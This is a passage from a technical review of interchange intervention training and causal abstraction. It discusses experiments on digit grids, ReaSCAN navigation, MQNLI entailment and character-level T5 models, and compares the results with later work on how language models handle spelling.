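In the example above, we can now copy the 2 from the source's bottom-left corner into the base's top-right corner. The pointer is still 1, so the label is 2. No training image has this combination of pointer and answer. If the ten digits are equally common, and so are the 16 kinds of swap, about 8% of typed swaps produce a combination that the split keeps out of training. The figure is 11% without the four plain kinds and zero under plain IIT.

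Typing adds the assumption, absent from the causal model itself, that a digit should have the same internal representation in every corner. A convolutional network can easily meet this assumption because it applies the same filters everywhere, so a 2 produces much the same activations wherever it appears. Typing also works for letters, which can occur in different positions too.

### Two other ways to use the causal model

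Geiger and colleagues compared IIT with two methods that draw on the same causal model. In multi-task training, a linear classifier for each corner tries to read the digit from the aligned quadrant, and its error trains the network as well as the classifier:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{multi}}(\theta,\varphi)=\sum_{x}\sum_{w}\mathrm{CE}\Big(Y_w(x),\ P^{\varphi_w}\big(Q_w(x)\big)\Big)$$

Here x is an input image, P is the classifier for corner w, and φ_w is that classifier's weights. This is in effect a probe that can also change the network. It trains each quadrant to hold its digit in an easily readable form, but it does not train the rest of the network to use that information.

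Data augmentation makes new training images by replacing a random quadrant of one randomly chosen image with a random quadrant of another, then using the causal model to label the result. This is the same operation as a typed swap, but done in the image instead of inside the network. Like typed IIT, it can put a 2 in the top-right corner.

### Results

All six networks learned the training images, but only three of them could do the test. The figures are percentages:

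| Training method | Accuracy, training | Accuracy, test | IIA, training | IIA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.10 | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Multi-task | 99.64 | 0.00 | 89.35 | 20.50 |
| IIT without typing | 99.41 | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |
| Data augmentation | 99.40 | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |
| Typed IIT | 99.60 | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |
| Typed IIT with multi-task | 99.60 | 96.01 | 99.10 | 96.64 |

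IIT worked on this task only with typing. The untyped network matched the causal model on 99.47% of training interventions but got almost every test image wrong. This illustrates the limit of the zero-loss theorem, which covers only the pairs of inputs in the sum.

Only the three methods that succeeded supply labels for the missing combinations. Standard training provides no information that digits are interchangeable between corners, and neither the images nor their labels imply it. Multi-task training adds the identity of all four digits, but only in combinations already in the training set. The gap between 0% and 94% therefore measures the value of the added knowledge, not the advantage of one learning method over another given the same information. Zhang and colleagues got 100% from ordinary training when the training images included every combination.

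Data augmentation is therefore the fairer comparison, and it comes within about three points of typed IIT. Geiger and colleagues attribute its shortfall to the training distribution, which remains skewed after augmentation because replacing one quadrant introduces at most one withheld digit, while each test image has three. But a typed swap also introduces at most one, so the skew does not explain why IIT did better. The paper gives a single figure for each method on this task, with no measure of how much results vary between training runs, so it is hard to interpret the three-point gap or the further two points gained by adding multi-task training to IIT.

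### What a swap in an early layer can show

Typed IIT and augmentation should give similar results. The first convolution in ResNet18 uses filters of 7 by 7 pixels, and after pooling each value depends on a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, which is too small to contain most digits. At this point, a quadrant holds something like a filtered picture of its digit, and the network has not yet recognised any digits. Only the values along the seams depend on pixels from a neighbouring block, and those pixels are mostly blank margin.

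Swapping two quadrants at this layer produces nearly the same activations as swapping the digits in the image and then running the first layer, so typed IIT at this layer is close to ordinary training on recombined images.

The position of the alignment also helps explain why multi-task training had so little effect. Its classifiers read the quadrants directly, so their errors can train only the weights before that point, those of the first convolution and the normalisation step that follows it. The IIT loss is computed from the network's final output, so it also trains all the later layers, which recognise the digits and apply the pointer rule.

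Geiger and colleagues conclude that the causal model is a "near perfect abstraction" of their best network. That reasonably describes an IIA of 96.64% under the definition of causal abstraction, but it is less informative about the network's inner workings than it sounds. The swaps show that the network treats the four quadrants as separate sources of information and combines them according to the pointer rule. A test of ordinary accuracy on recombined images would show nearly as much, and for each of the three successful methods, test accuracy and test IIA differ by little more than one point. The swaps do not show how or where the network recognises the digits and chooses among them, because both happen after the aligned layer.

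Geiger and colleagues found that aligning the variables with layers closer to the output was ineffective. Such an alignment would have been more revealing, because the network could have identified the digits by then. They also found that each quadrant had to lie directly above the digit it stood for, and they suggest this is because convolutions are local. Information about the top-left digit starts in the top-left quadrant, and a convolution can move it only a short distance. In later layers, each value depends on a larger part of the image, so the digits begin to mix. The grids also shrink. For an input of this size, the last two stages of ResNet18 have grids of 5 by 5 and 3 by 3, which do not divide evenly into quadrants. The choice of where to align the variables also mattered in the paper's other experiments.

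The authors also use locality to explain why the standard network reached an IIA of 88.80% on training data without any training on interventions. They take this as a sign that ResNet is inherently modular. However, a network that answered correctly but did not respond to swaps at all would score about 62%, because half of all swaps replace a digit that the pointer does not select, and some of the others happen to leave the answer unchanged.

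There is a ceiling too, if the figure covers typed swaps. Since 8% to 11% of those call for an answer that never occurs in training, a network that refuses to give such answers can reach only 89% to 92%. The standard network is at or near that limit, so it seems to have handled almost every swap except the ones that its training data had taught it to get wrong. This supports the authors' view of ResNet more strongly than the raw number does. (The untyped network's 99.47% is above the ceiling and probably comes from a different mix of swaps.)

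The same reasoning explains why the standard network has an IIA of 20.60% on the test set despite an accuracy of zero. Some typed swaps between test images move a digit into the selected corner that training allowed there, such as a 5 into the top right, and the network can answer those correctly. They make up between 17% and 22% of typed swaps, depending on whether the plain ones count, so we should expect an IIA of about 20% from a network that has learned nothing about the missing combinations.

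## Following commands in a grid world and judging whether one sentence entails another

The other two experiments in the 2022 paper use language. In one, a network reads a command and a map and outputs a series of moves. In the other, a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The intermediate variables in both tasks are further from the input than the digits were, because a filtered picture of part of the input can represent a handwritten digit but not "three columns to the east" or the relation between two verb phrases.

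### Commands on a six-by-six grid

The navigation task comes from *ReaSCAN* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2021). A grid of 36 cells contains an agent, which starts facing east, and objects of different colours, shapes and sizes. Given a command such as "walk to the small red square", the network has to output the agent's actions one at a time, for example "walk", "turn left" or "push". An answer counts as correct only if the whole sequence matches.

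Wu and colleagues designed the grids so that a network needs every word of the description to find the target. In gSCAN, the benchmark they started from, half the description was often enough. On gSCAN's test of the phrase "yellow square", both words were necessary in only 62.7% of examples. ReaSCAN adds distractors that fit part of the description, such as a yellow circle and a red square. Size words are relative, so an object of size 2 can be the small one in one grid and the big one in another.

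Full ReaSCAN commands can contain relative clauses, such as "that is in the same row as the blue circle". Geiger and colleagues used only the simplest commands, which have none.

Their target causal model works in four steps:

1. Read the target's size, colour and shape from the command.
2. Find the object in the grid that fits.
3. Compute the horizontal and vertical distances from the agent to that object, each between −5 and 5.
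4. Produce the actions from the two distances and the manner of movement in the command.

The network is the simpler of the two baselines from the ReaSCAN paper. A convolutional network encodes the grid, and an LSTM encodes the command. An LSTM reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers, called its state, after each item. This one reads the command in both directions, so its state at the noun can also carry information about the adjectives. A second LSTM, the decoder, then produces the actions.

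The alignment covers five variables. The encoder's state at the noun has 75 numbers, which Geiger and colleagues divided into three blocks of 25, one each for size, colour and shape. The decoder's starting state has 100 numbers, of which the first 50 stand for the vertical distance and the other 50 for the horizontal distance.

### Changing only the horizontal distance

Suppose that in the base input the target is three columns east and two rows south of the agent, and in the source input it is two columns west and one row north. We copy the horizontal distance from source to base and leave everything else alone:

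| | Horizontal | Vertical | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 east | 2 south | walk, walk, walk, turn right, walk, walk |
| Source | 2 west | 1 north | turn left, turn left, walk, walk, turn right, walk |
| After the interchange | 2 west | 2 south | turn left, turn left, walk, walk, turn left, walk, walk |

The matching intervention in the network overwrites the last 50 numbers of the decoder's starting state. The last row of the table is the counterfactual label, which differs from both ordinary answers.

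The new route probably ends at an empty cell. This doesn't affect the causal model, because its last step uses the distances and the command but not the grid. The task is harder for the network, because its decoder can attend to the command and the grid at every step, and the grid still shows the target in the east. To produce the right label, the decoder has to rely on its starting state and ignore the target's position in the grid. Ordinary training never requires this, because the starting state and the grid always agree on ordinary inputs.

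### Four kinds of unfamiliar example

Geiger and colleagues generated four test sets, each containing something that the training commands leave out:

- **Novel colour.** No training command mentions a yellow square, although about 6,100 mention a yellow circle and as many a red square.
- **Novel size.** No training command mentions a small cylinder.
- **Novel direction.** The target is never southwest of the agent in training.
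- **Novel length.** Training sequences have at most 10 actions, and test sequences have 11, 12 or 13. Thirteen is the maximum, for a target five columns west and five rows south.

The table gives percentages averaged over three training runs, with the spread between runs in brackets. IIA also requires the whole action sequence to match.

| Test set | Measure | Standard | Multi-task | IIT | IIT with multi-task |
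|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel colour | Accuracy | 55.98 (6.31) | 76.91 (5.02) | 74.12 (6.00) | 80.37 (0.88) |
| | IIA | 44.26 (2.76) | 68.42 (0.20) | 70.63 (9.33) | 70.73 (6.86) |
| Novel size | Accuracy | 41.67 (6.24) | 39.46 (7.68) | 65.65 (4.26) | 74.84 (0.04) |
| | IIA | 35.57 (2.64) | 45.83 (2.45) | 65.18 (2.84) | 75.34 (0.91) |
| Novel direction | Accuracy | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.26 (0.14) | 14.72 (3.54) |
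| | IIA | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 5.24 (3.07) | 11.79 (2.57) |
| Novel length | Accuracy | 5.72 (3.44) | 9.05 (5.28) | 10.20 (6.08) | 25.82 (0.37) |
| | IIA | 0.30 (0.21) | 0.19 (0.05) | 4.75 (2.06) | 8.49 (1.53) |

The clearest gain from IIT is on novel sizes, where it beats multi-task training by 26 points. On novel colours, the difference between the two methods is within the spread between runs. On novel lengths, IIT leads by about one point, with spreads of five or six, though Geiger and colleagues also count this as a win for IIT.

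Novel direction and novel length remain mostly unsolved. Even the best network gets about 85% of the southwest targets and 74% of the long routes wrong.

This failure is surprising because plain swaps can create some of the combinations withheld from training. In the digit task, only typed swaps could supply them. Here, each of the first three test sets withholds a pairing of two variables, such as yellow with square or west with south, and a plain swap can create that pairing from two permitted examples. The swap worked through above, for example, has a southwest route as its label. If agents and targets are spread evenly over the grid, about 9% of horizontal swaps between training examples require a southwest route. Some swaps also require more than ten actions. Unless someone filters these pairs out, IIT trains the network on the answers that the test requires, yet IIT alone gets only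 0.26% of southwest targets right.

One possible explanation is that such a swap trains the encoder and decoder unequally. The decoder receives "west" and "south" together, but each comes from a run in which the target was not to the southwest. The encoder never has to process a grid with a southwest target during training, so it may not encode both distances correctly when it is first given one. Multi-task training acts on what the encoder represents, which would explain why the combination reaches 14.72% when neither method works alone. Testing this would require measuring IIA for the distance variables on the training data, separately for swaps that produce southwest routes.

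Because the swaps carry this extra information, the comparison with standard training has the same weakness as in the digit task. Data augmentation showed how much of the gain in that task came from the added examples, but the navigation experiment didn't include it. We therefore can't tell whether training on recombined commands and grids would have done as well as internal swaps.

The choice of alignment mattered here too. Geiger and colleagues report that performance changed substantially when they mapped the variables to different hidden states or paired base and source inputs differently.

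### Better architectures on the same benchmark

The network in this experiment was weak even in 2022. Wu and colleagues had already compared it with a network that treats the objects as nodes in a graph, using the original ReaSCAN test sets, which include relative clauses. For commands with an unseen "yellow square", the simpler network scored 50.36% and the graph network scored 92.25%. For "small cylinder", the scores were 50.98% and 87.46%.

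Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, raised these two scores to 99.6% and 98.9% with a Transformer. They encoded the position of each cell explicitly and had the network process the command and the grid separately before combining them. They trained it in the ordinary way, without a causal model. The test sets differ from those in the IIT experiment, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a network can evidently learn to combine familiar colours, sizes and shapes without anyone specifying the algorithm.

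Sikarwar and colleagues also added the target's true position to the command, and accuracy rose to 99.9% on all seven of the original test sets. The difficulty was therefore in finding the target rather than walking to it. However, none of those sets tests directions or route lengths withheld from training, which is where the IIT network failed.

Later attempts at ReaSCAN seem to have kept changing the architecture or the training examples, as in *Syntax-Guided Transformers* (2023) and *Improved Compositional Generalization by Generating Demonstrations for Meta-Learning* (2023). The second paper describes a gSCAN method closer to the idea behind IIT, in which Ruis and Lake (2022) split the task into modules for perception, navigation and other steps, trained each on its own outputs, and connected them only at test time. Their method sets the division of labour in advance, while IIT tries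 to induce it inside a single network.

### Entailment between sentences with several quantifiers

The last experiment uses MQNLI, a collection of artificial sentence pairs from Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. Every sentence has a subject, a verb and an object. Subject and object each have a quantifier ("every", "some", "no" or "not every"), and there may also be adjectives, an adverb and "does not". For example:

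- First sentence: every baker happily eats some stale bread.
- Second sentence: some angry baker does not eat some bread.

If "not" applies to the whole phrase "eat some bread", the second sentence contradicts the first. Two different nouns or verbs always count as unrelated, so all the difficulty comes from how the quantifiers, negations and modifiers interact. The template allows more than 10²⁶ sentence pairs.

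The causal model from the 2021 study computes relations between matching phrases, starting with single words and working up to whole sentences. For IIT, Geiger and colleagues kept one intermediate variable, the relation between the two quantified verb phrases. Each phrase consists of the adverb, the verb and the object with its quantifier and adjective. In the example, "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eats some bread". The model combines this relation with the rest of the two sentences to get the final label.

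An interchange intervention keeps the rest and replaces the relation. With the bakers as the base, three possible values of the variable give three different labels:

| Relation | Verb phrases that have this relation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The first entails the second (base value) | happily eats some stale bread / eats some bread | contradiction |
| The second entails the first | eats some bread / happily eats some stale bread | neutral |
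| Exactly one of the two is true | eats no bread / eats some bread | entailment |

The source can be about professors and chairs, since only the relation between its verb phrases matters.

Geiger and colleagues built the dataset in 2019 to be hard but fair. They call a training set fair if it would let a simple learner answer every test question by knowing the tree of phrases and memorising what each step does with each possible input. On the hardest fair version, four standard networks scored between 47% and 54%. The better of two networks with the tree built into their structure reached 90%, slightly more than the fine-tuned BERT of 2021.

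That simple learner also receives the correct relation for every pair of phrases during training. In 2019, all the networks failed the hardest test without this information. In the 2022 experiment, BERT trained only on complete sentences. Multi-task training and IIT added information about one phrase relation, but standard training did not. By the 2019 definition, the task was no longer fair to the standard network, so comparing the other methods with it again partly measures the value of the added information.

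### Which layer of BERT can hold the relation

At each of its 12 layers, BERT keeps a separate state for every word, which is a list of 768 numbers. Geiger and colleagues aligned the relation with the state for the first sentence's verb and trained separate networks with the alignment at layer 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. They drew 20 sources for each of 50,000 base examples, aiming for half of the sources to change the label, so a network that ignored the swaps would be wrong about half the time.

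IIT brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100% when the alignment was at layer 6 or later, and adding multi-task training helped further there. Accuracy was lower when the alignment was in the first few layers.

The threshold probably exists because the relation depends on ten positions, five in each sentence, and the verb occupies only one of them. The model has to bring information from the other nine into the verb's state through attention, one layer at a time, and compute or at least store there what the relation depends on. This fits an earlier analysis of BERT without IIT, in which Geiger and colleagues (2021) found that the best location for a smaller relation, the one between the two object noun phrases, was in the fourth layer.

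In the digit task, only an early layer worked, where the digits had not yet mixed. Here the pieces start out scattered, and the network first has to bring them together. A researcher choosing where to locate a variable therefore needs some idea of how information moves through the architecture.

### Perfect answers with a low IIA

Data augmentation also solved the task. Geiger and colleagues replaced the verb phrases in one example with those from another, used the causal model to label the result, and trained BERT on these new sentence pairs. BERT then had perfect accuracy on the evaluation set but very low IIA. They consider the perfect accuracy unsurprising, since the new examples remove the gap between training and test data.

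In the digit task, the augmented network's IIA was close to the IIT network's, because the internal swap had nearly the same effect as a swap in the image. In MQNLI, augmentation replaces the verb phrases in the text, so every state in the network reflects the new phrases. The interchange intervention replaces only the state above a single word, and all the other words, including those in the original verb phrases, keep their states from the base run.

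To give the counterfactual answer, the network has to take the relation from the verb's state and ignore conflicting evidence everywhere else. No sentence pair, augmented or not, contains such a conflict. A network that spreads the relation over several words, or reads it from the object nouns, can answer every question correctly and still fail most swaps, so IIT penalises it but augmentation doesn't.

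This is the clearest demonstration in the paper that a network can behave correctly without implementing the intended mechanism. It also weakens part of the reasoning behind the experiment. In the 2021 analysis, BERT represented phrase relations only partially, and Geiger and colleagues predicted that teaching it to represent the relation above the verb fully would solve the task. The IIT results confirmed the prediction, but the augmented network reached the same accuracy without passing the test for that representation. Representing the relation is therefore one way to solve MQNLI, but not a requirement.

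The low IIA concerns a single location, so it supports a narrower claim than Geiger and colleagues' conclusion that IIT is necessary for an interpretable solution. The augmented network might compute the relation above a different word. It might also store the relation in only part of the verb's state, in which case swapping the whole state would also replace information that should have stayed in place. In the BERT model, which was trained without IIT, the best group of single neurons that Geiger and colleagues found for the relation between two words reached an IIA of only 64%, but DAS located the relation perfectly. A similar search in the augmented MQNLI network would show whether it lacks the relation or keeps it elsewhere.

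### Later work on entailment

There seems to be no later attempt at MQNLI with intervention-based training. Research on how language models judge entailment has instead analysed models as they are. In *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024) intervened on the input sentences of several models similar to BERT and measured how strongly the answers depended on relevant and irrelevant features. Some models with high accuracy had weaknesses on this test, and some less accurate ones did better, so MQNLI is not the only entailment task where accurate answers don't guarantee the right mechanism.

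Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, applied DAS to two much larger models with frozen weights, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. The models read one or more assumptions and a claim, and answer that the claim is true, false or undetermined. The proposed causal model has two main variables. The matching variable m is 1 if an assumption describes the same event as the claim and 0 otherwise. The relative polarity ρ is +1 if both sentences are affirmative or both are negative, and −1 if they differ. The answer depends on the product:

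$$m\rho=+1:\ \text{true}\qquad m\rho=-1:\ \text{false}\qquad m\rho=0:\ \text{undetermined}$$

For "John did not visit PlaceA" and "John visited PlaceA", m is 1 and ρ is −1, so the claim is false. At the last word of the claim, IIA was at least 99.8% for ρ and between 88% and 91% for m. This is a stricter measure than usual, because Doan and colleagues report the worst result across several control conditions instead of the average.

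The result for ρ is still weaker than it appears. When the events match, ρ determines the answer, so the directions that DAS found may hold the true-or-false decision rather than ρ itself. Doan and colleagues tested this by copying ρ from pairs whose events did not match into pairs whose events did. When the source and base had the same ρ, the answer should have stayed the same, but it did in at most 13.5% of cases.

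Their causal model also can't handle quantified subjects, which every sentence in MQNLI has. Given "No one visited PlaceA" and the claim "John visited PlaceA", it finds no matching event and returns "undetermined", although the claim is false.

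## Teaching a subword model which letters its tokens contain

Most language models don't receive the letters of a word separately, whereas in the digit-reading task each digit appeared in its own quadrant of the image. In *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022) taught such a model how its input is spelled. They used typed IIT, which also copies values between different variables of the same type.

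### Why the letters are missing from the input

A language model reads text in chunks called tokens. Many tokens are whole words, and most of the others are pieces of words, called subwords. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build the list of tokens, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a large body of text into a new symbol. The network receives only each token's number in the list, which it uses to look up a set of learned values. If "cat" were token 4712 and "cats" token 9035, the numbers would not show that the words share three letters.

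Models still learn some spelling. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) trained probes to decide from a token's learned values whether it contains a given letter. The probes were right 84.0% of the time for GPT-J and 75.5% for GPT-2, two older open models, compared with 50% for guessing. Huang and colleagues cite a 2022 study for a lower error rate, about 10% for the best models, but Sato and Sasano point out that the high scores in that study apply only to the letter z.

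Some of this knowledge comes from the tokenizer, the program that splits the text. When Sato and Sasano replaced every letter in the training text with a random one, probes on the resulting model still scored 58.2%, compared with 50.0% when whole words served as tokens. If the tokenizer merges "b" with "c" early on, it will rarely split "bc", so a token that ends in "b" will rarely come just before one that starts with "c". Over billions of tokens, such patterns carry information about first and last letters. Reversing a word requires much more information, because the model must know every letter in the right order.

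### Copying a letter from one position to another

The causal model for reversing a three-letter string has one intermediate variable per letter and outputs the three values in reverse order. If the base is "abc" and the source is "def", the ordinary output on the base is "cba". Setting the base's third letter to the source's first letter, "d", changes the causal model's output to "dba", which becomes the counterfactual label.

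The network is T5-small, a Transformer with 60 million weights. Its encoder processes the input in six layers, and its decoder writes the output in another six. At each token, the encoder's state has 512 numbers. No token has more than 16 letters, so Huang and colleagues gave each letter a slot of 16 numbers and reserved the remaining 256 for other information:

$$h=(c_1,\,c_2,\,\dots,\,c_{16},\,r),\qquad c_k\in\mathbb{R}^{16},\quad r\in\mathbb{R}^{256}$$

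The slot c_k is aligned with the token's k-th letter. If each string is treated as a single token, the swap copies c₁ from the run on "def" into c₃ in the run on "abc". The later layers then continue, and the output is compared with "dba". For reversal, the slots are in the encoder's first layer, although the choice matters little because the decoder can reverse the letters by itself. Tasks that depend on which word the letters form need an early layer, so that the layers above can use the letters.

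Plain IIT would copy third letters only into third slots, and the label here would be "fba". Each slot could then have its own code for the alphabet, and the network would have to learn up to 16 separate codes for "d". With typed swaps, the pattern that stands for "d" in the first slot also has to work as a "d" in the third, which pushes the network towards using the same code for a letter in all slots. Unlike the convolutional network in the digit task, T5 computes each slot with different weights, so it has to learn this shared code from the swaps.

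The network could reach zero loss without using the same code for a letter in every slot. For example, the third slot could have a different pattern for "d" from the other slots, if the later layers accepted both patterns. A single code is simpler, and the way Huang and colleagues handle unseen tokens tests how close the network comes to having one.

Their training also differs from the basic objective because it changes several letters at once, up to 8 in the simpler tasks and up to 64 when the input is a phrase. The loss therefore covers joint interventions, although all the letters copied in a given swap come from the same source.

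For reversal, a simple rule gives the label for any altered string. Unscrambling a word or correcting its spelling requires a dictionary, so Huang and colleagues kept an altered string only if it already occurred as an input in the training data, and used the label it had there. For example, a swap that turns "tac" into "bac" is usable only if the training data already pair "bac" with "cab". On these tasks, IIT therefore adds no new pairs of strings and answers, unlike in the digit task, where new combinations explained much of the gain. It does add the spelling of each token, because the program needs the right letter in each slot. For reversal, the altered strings can be new, and Huang and colleagues did not compare IIT with ordinary training on the same extra strings.

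### Spelling out tokens that never occurred in training

Training on swaps can't by itself fill the slots correctly for a token that was absent from the training data. Huang and colleagues fill them by hand. They run the trained network on 2,000 training examples, collect the slot vectors for each letter ℓ, and average them:

$$\bar{c}_{\ell}=\frac{1}{|S_\ell|}\sum_{(x,k)\in S_\ell}c_k(x)$$

Here S_ℓ is the set of pairs (x, k) for which the letter ℓ occurs in slot k of token x. To reverse the unseen token "stressed", they feed the network familiar tokens that total eight letters, such as those in "smargana" ("anagrams" backwards). They then overwrite the eight letter slots with the averages for s, t, r, e, s, s, e and d. If the later layers rely on the slots, the output is "desserts".

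This step contributes to all the gains on unseen tokens reported below. At test time, the program looks up the token's spelling and writes it into the network, while the ordinary T5 receives only an unfamiliar token number. IIT makes this step possible, since the ordinary model has no letter slots to write to, but the comparison covers the whole procedure and not just the training. Huang and colleagues don't report scores for the IIT network on unseen tokens without the averages.

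### Six tasks, from reversal to word search

All six tasks involve rearranging or changing letters, but they differ in how much they depend on meaning and context:

- **Reversal.** "txpraa" becomes "aarpxt". The strings need not be words.
- **Unit conversion.** "convert 1.23 m to cm" gives "123", which only requires moving the decimal point.
- **Unscrambling.** "tkneti" becomes "kitten".
- **Spelling correction.** "misspellde" becomes "misspelled". One test set uses errors that people really made.
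- **Spelling correction in context.** "actuall" becomes "actual" before "name" but "actually" in "was actuall happy".
- **Word search.** The input is a definition and 24 letters, and the answer is a word that fits the definition and appears backwards among the letters. For "color" and "augustmacaronihsilgneerg", it is "green". The words run backwards because the tokenizer would often give away a forward word by making it a single token.

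Huang and colleagues compared IIT with ordinary training of the same T5, with a T5 whose input they split into single letters, and with ByT5, a model that reads and writes individual bytes (one byte per English letter). ByT5 has 300 million weights, five times as many as T5-small. The figures are the percentage of outputs that are entirely correct:

| Test | T5 | T5 with IIT | T5, letters as input | ByT5 |
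|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal, seen tokens | 49.29 | 59.72 | 53.42 | 99.22 |
| Reversal, unseen tokens | 0.25 | 28.01 | 17.94 | 99.09 |
| Unit conversion, seen | 86.84 | 95.02 | 94.07 | 99.68 |
| Unit conversion, unseen | 65.00 | 67.65 | 79.08 | 84.39 |
| Unscrambling, seen | 97.80 | 98.97 | 99.46 | 99.19 |
| Unscrambling, unseen | 2.91 | 72.63 | 72.96 | 74.71 |
| Spelling, seen | 69.29 | 77.02 | 78.54 | 76.14 |
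| Spelling, unseen | 63.21 | 63.91 | 82.08 | 80.08 |
| Spelling, real errors | 44.85 | 51.79 | 55.59 | 31.32 |
| Spelling in context, context not needed | 58.11 | 67.00 | 73.49 | 72.88 |
| Spelling in context, context needed | 36.59 | 46.55 | 45.26 | 33.66 |
| Word search, unseen tokens | 24.07 | 61.27 | 85.74 | 68.62 |
| Word search, overlapping words | 93.65 | 94.27 | 91.79 | 72.67 |
| Word search, reworded definitions | 71.17 | 72.19 | 62.70 | 84.06 |
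| Word search, overlapping and reworded | 64.13 | 64.82 | 51.11 | 57.52 |

IIT improved on ordinary training in every row. The average gain over the five unseen-token tests is about 28 points, mostly from unscrambling, word search and reversal. The gain on the hardest word search is only 0.69 points. The scores are averages over several runs, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied, so a difference that small could be noise.

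The byte model easily wins when only the form of the string matters. IIT gives the best result of the four when the right spelling depends on context and when the word search combines overlapping words with reworded definitions. But splitting the input into letters is a strong alternative. It beats IIT in eight of the fifteen rows and trails it by only 1.29 points in the context-dependent spelling test.

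The IIT network still fails to reverse 40% of strings made of familiar tokens, probably because the decoder has to find tokens that spell the reversed string, while the letter slots hold only the spelling of the input tokens. When Huang and colleagues had T5 write its output letter by letter, ordinary training reached 99.15% accuracy on seen tokens and 5.73% on unseen ones. IIT raised these to 99.73% and 87.72%.

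The 87.72% score is also the best evidence that the network's code for a letter doesn't depend on its position. The averages combine vectors from many words and slots, and an answer counts only if every letter is in the right place. The network could not score so high unless its later layers used roughly the same pattern for a letter in every position.

Better spelling helped so little on the hardest word search because answers also had to fit a definition. IIT raised the share of answers that occurred among the letters from 67.80% to 72.96%, but the share that fitted the definition stayed at about 68%. ByT5's answers were almost always among the letters (99.68%), but only 57.67% of them fitted the definition.

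### Letters form clusters in the trained states

Huang and colleagues also projected the 16-number vectors from about 2,000 examples onto two dimensions. In the IIT networks, the vectors form a separate cluster for each letter. Vowels tend to lie near each other and away from the consonants, with "y" mostly in between. The loss rewards vectors that the later layers can distinguish, but it doesn't specifically reward separating vowels from consonants, so that separation must come from the pre-trained model or the tasks.

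The same positions in the ordinary T5 show no clusters, but this is limited evidence that it lacks letter information, because nothing in ordinary training favors putting letters in those positions. The information could lie along other directions, as in the AND network, which distributed alignment search handled by rotating the axes. The paper does not report IIA for either network, so the direct evidence that the positions affect the output is the success of the averaged vectors.

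### Language models and letters since 2022

Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-3 (davinci-003, as available in December 2022), which has 175 billion weights. Instead of training it, they gave it up to 50 solved examples in the prompt. It reversed 46.4% of strings, slightly fewer than the ordinary T5, and 75.8% when hyphens separated the letters. On unscrambling, however, the hyphens lowered its accuracy from 50.8% to 16.2%. It scored 78.4% on context-dependent spelling, far above any version of T5, so a much larger model could compensate for not seeing individual letters where knowledge of English was more useful.

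That comparison is now four years old. In *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025), GPT-4o correctly counted how often a letter occurs in a word 89.45% of the time, but found the position of its first or last occurrence only about 64% of the time. Accuracy in locating a letter fell as the token containing it got longer, while counting accuracy was only weakly related to how the tokenizer split the word.

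Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, largely avoid the problem by spelling words out. In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) asked models to work out the final text from a log of keystrokes that included backspaces. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0%, while the reasoning models GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% and 94%. The reasoning models broke tokens into letters as they worked, which made their answers much longer. GPT-5 used about 1,000 tokens per answer on these tasks, while GPT-4 used 22. Spelling a word out does not guarantee a correct count. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode spells "seventeen" correctly but keeps saying that it has three e's. According to an OpenAI employee, the voice mode was running an older model.

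*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with 2 to 32 billion weights and found that results depend heavily on the task. Most of the larger models scored at least 90% on tasks such as giving a string's length or checking whether it contains a letter. When asked for the number of edits that separate two strings, the best model scored 89.0% and no other exceeded 43.0%. No model scored above 6.75% at extracting the text between two character positions in a document, but the documents average more than 2,000 characters, so this task tests counting over long stretches as much as spelling.

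*Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that tokens are still an obstacle. It compares byte and subword models of matching sizes, trained on about the same amount of text. On CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and editing tasks, the largest byte model scored 99.93% and its subword counterpart 80.83%. At swapping two letters in a word, they scored 100% and 18.0%. The subword model did far better at swapping letters in random strings (89.5%), probably because tokenizers split those into shorter pieces.

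The byte models of Wang and colleagues also answered general questions slightly better than subword models of the same size, though they needed more computation and predicted text less well than subword models given the same amount of training computation. ByT5's poor results on context-dependent spelling may therefore be due more to that model than to reading letters in general.

Subword models can also learn more about letters without a change to their input. Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues found in *The Strawberry Problem* that letter skills emerge suddenly and late in the training of these models, which suggests that more direct practice could help. *Bolmo* (2025) supports this. Converting the subword model Olmo 3 to bytes raised its CUTE score from 56.9 to 78.6, but further training of the original on the same data, about 0.04% of which was letter exercises, raised it to 72.9. About three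 quarters of the improvement therefore required no change to the tokens. Ordinary training on spelling exercises would be a natural method to compare with IIT, but Huang and colleagues did not include it.

A model can also encode information about a word's letters and still answer questions about them wrongly. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models with 2 to 9 billion weights to say immediately how often a letter occurs in a word. The models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Yet probes at the word's last token recovered the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers, even when the model's answer was wrong. Probes did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, and the last layers shifted probability from the right count to a default such as "1".

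The probes can already decode the letters, so a method that only made them easier to decode would not fix this fault. IIT also trains the layers that have to use the letters, but Datta and colleagues did not test whether any further training fixes it.

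## Using another network as the target: distillation and explanation

In every experiment described so far, researchers wrote the target algorithm themselves. The IIT loss also allows a trained network to be the target, because interchange interventions work on networks as well as on algorithms. Researchers have used networks as targets to make a language model smaller and to explain classifiers' decisions.

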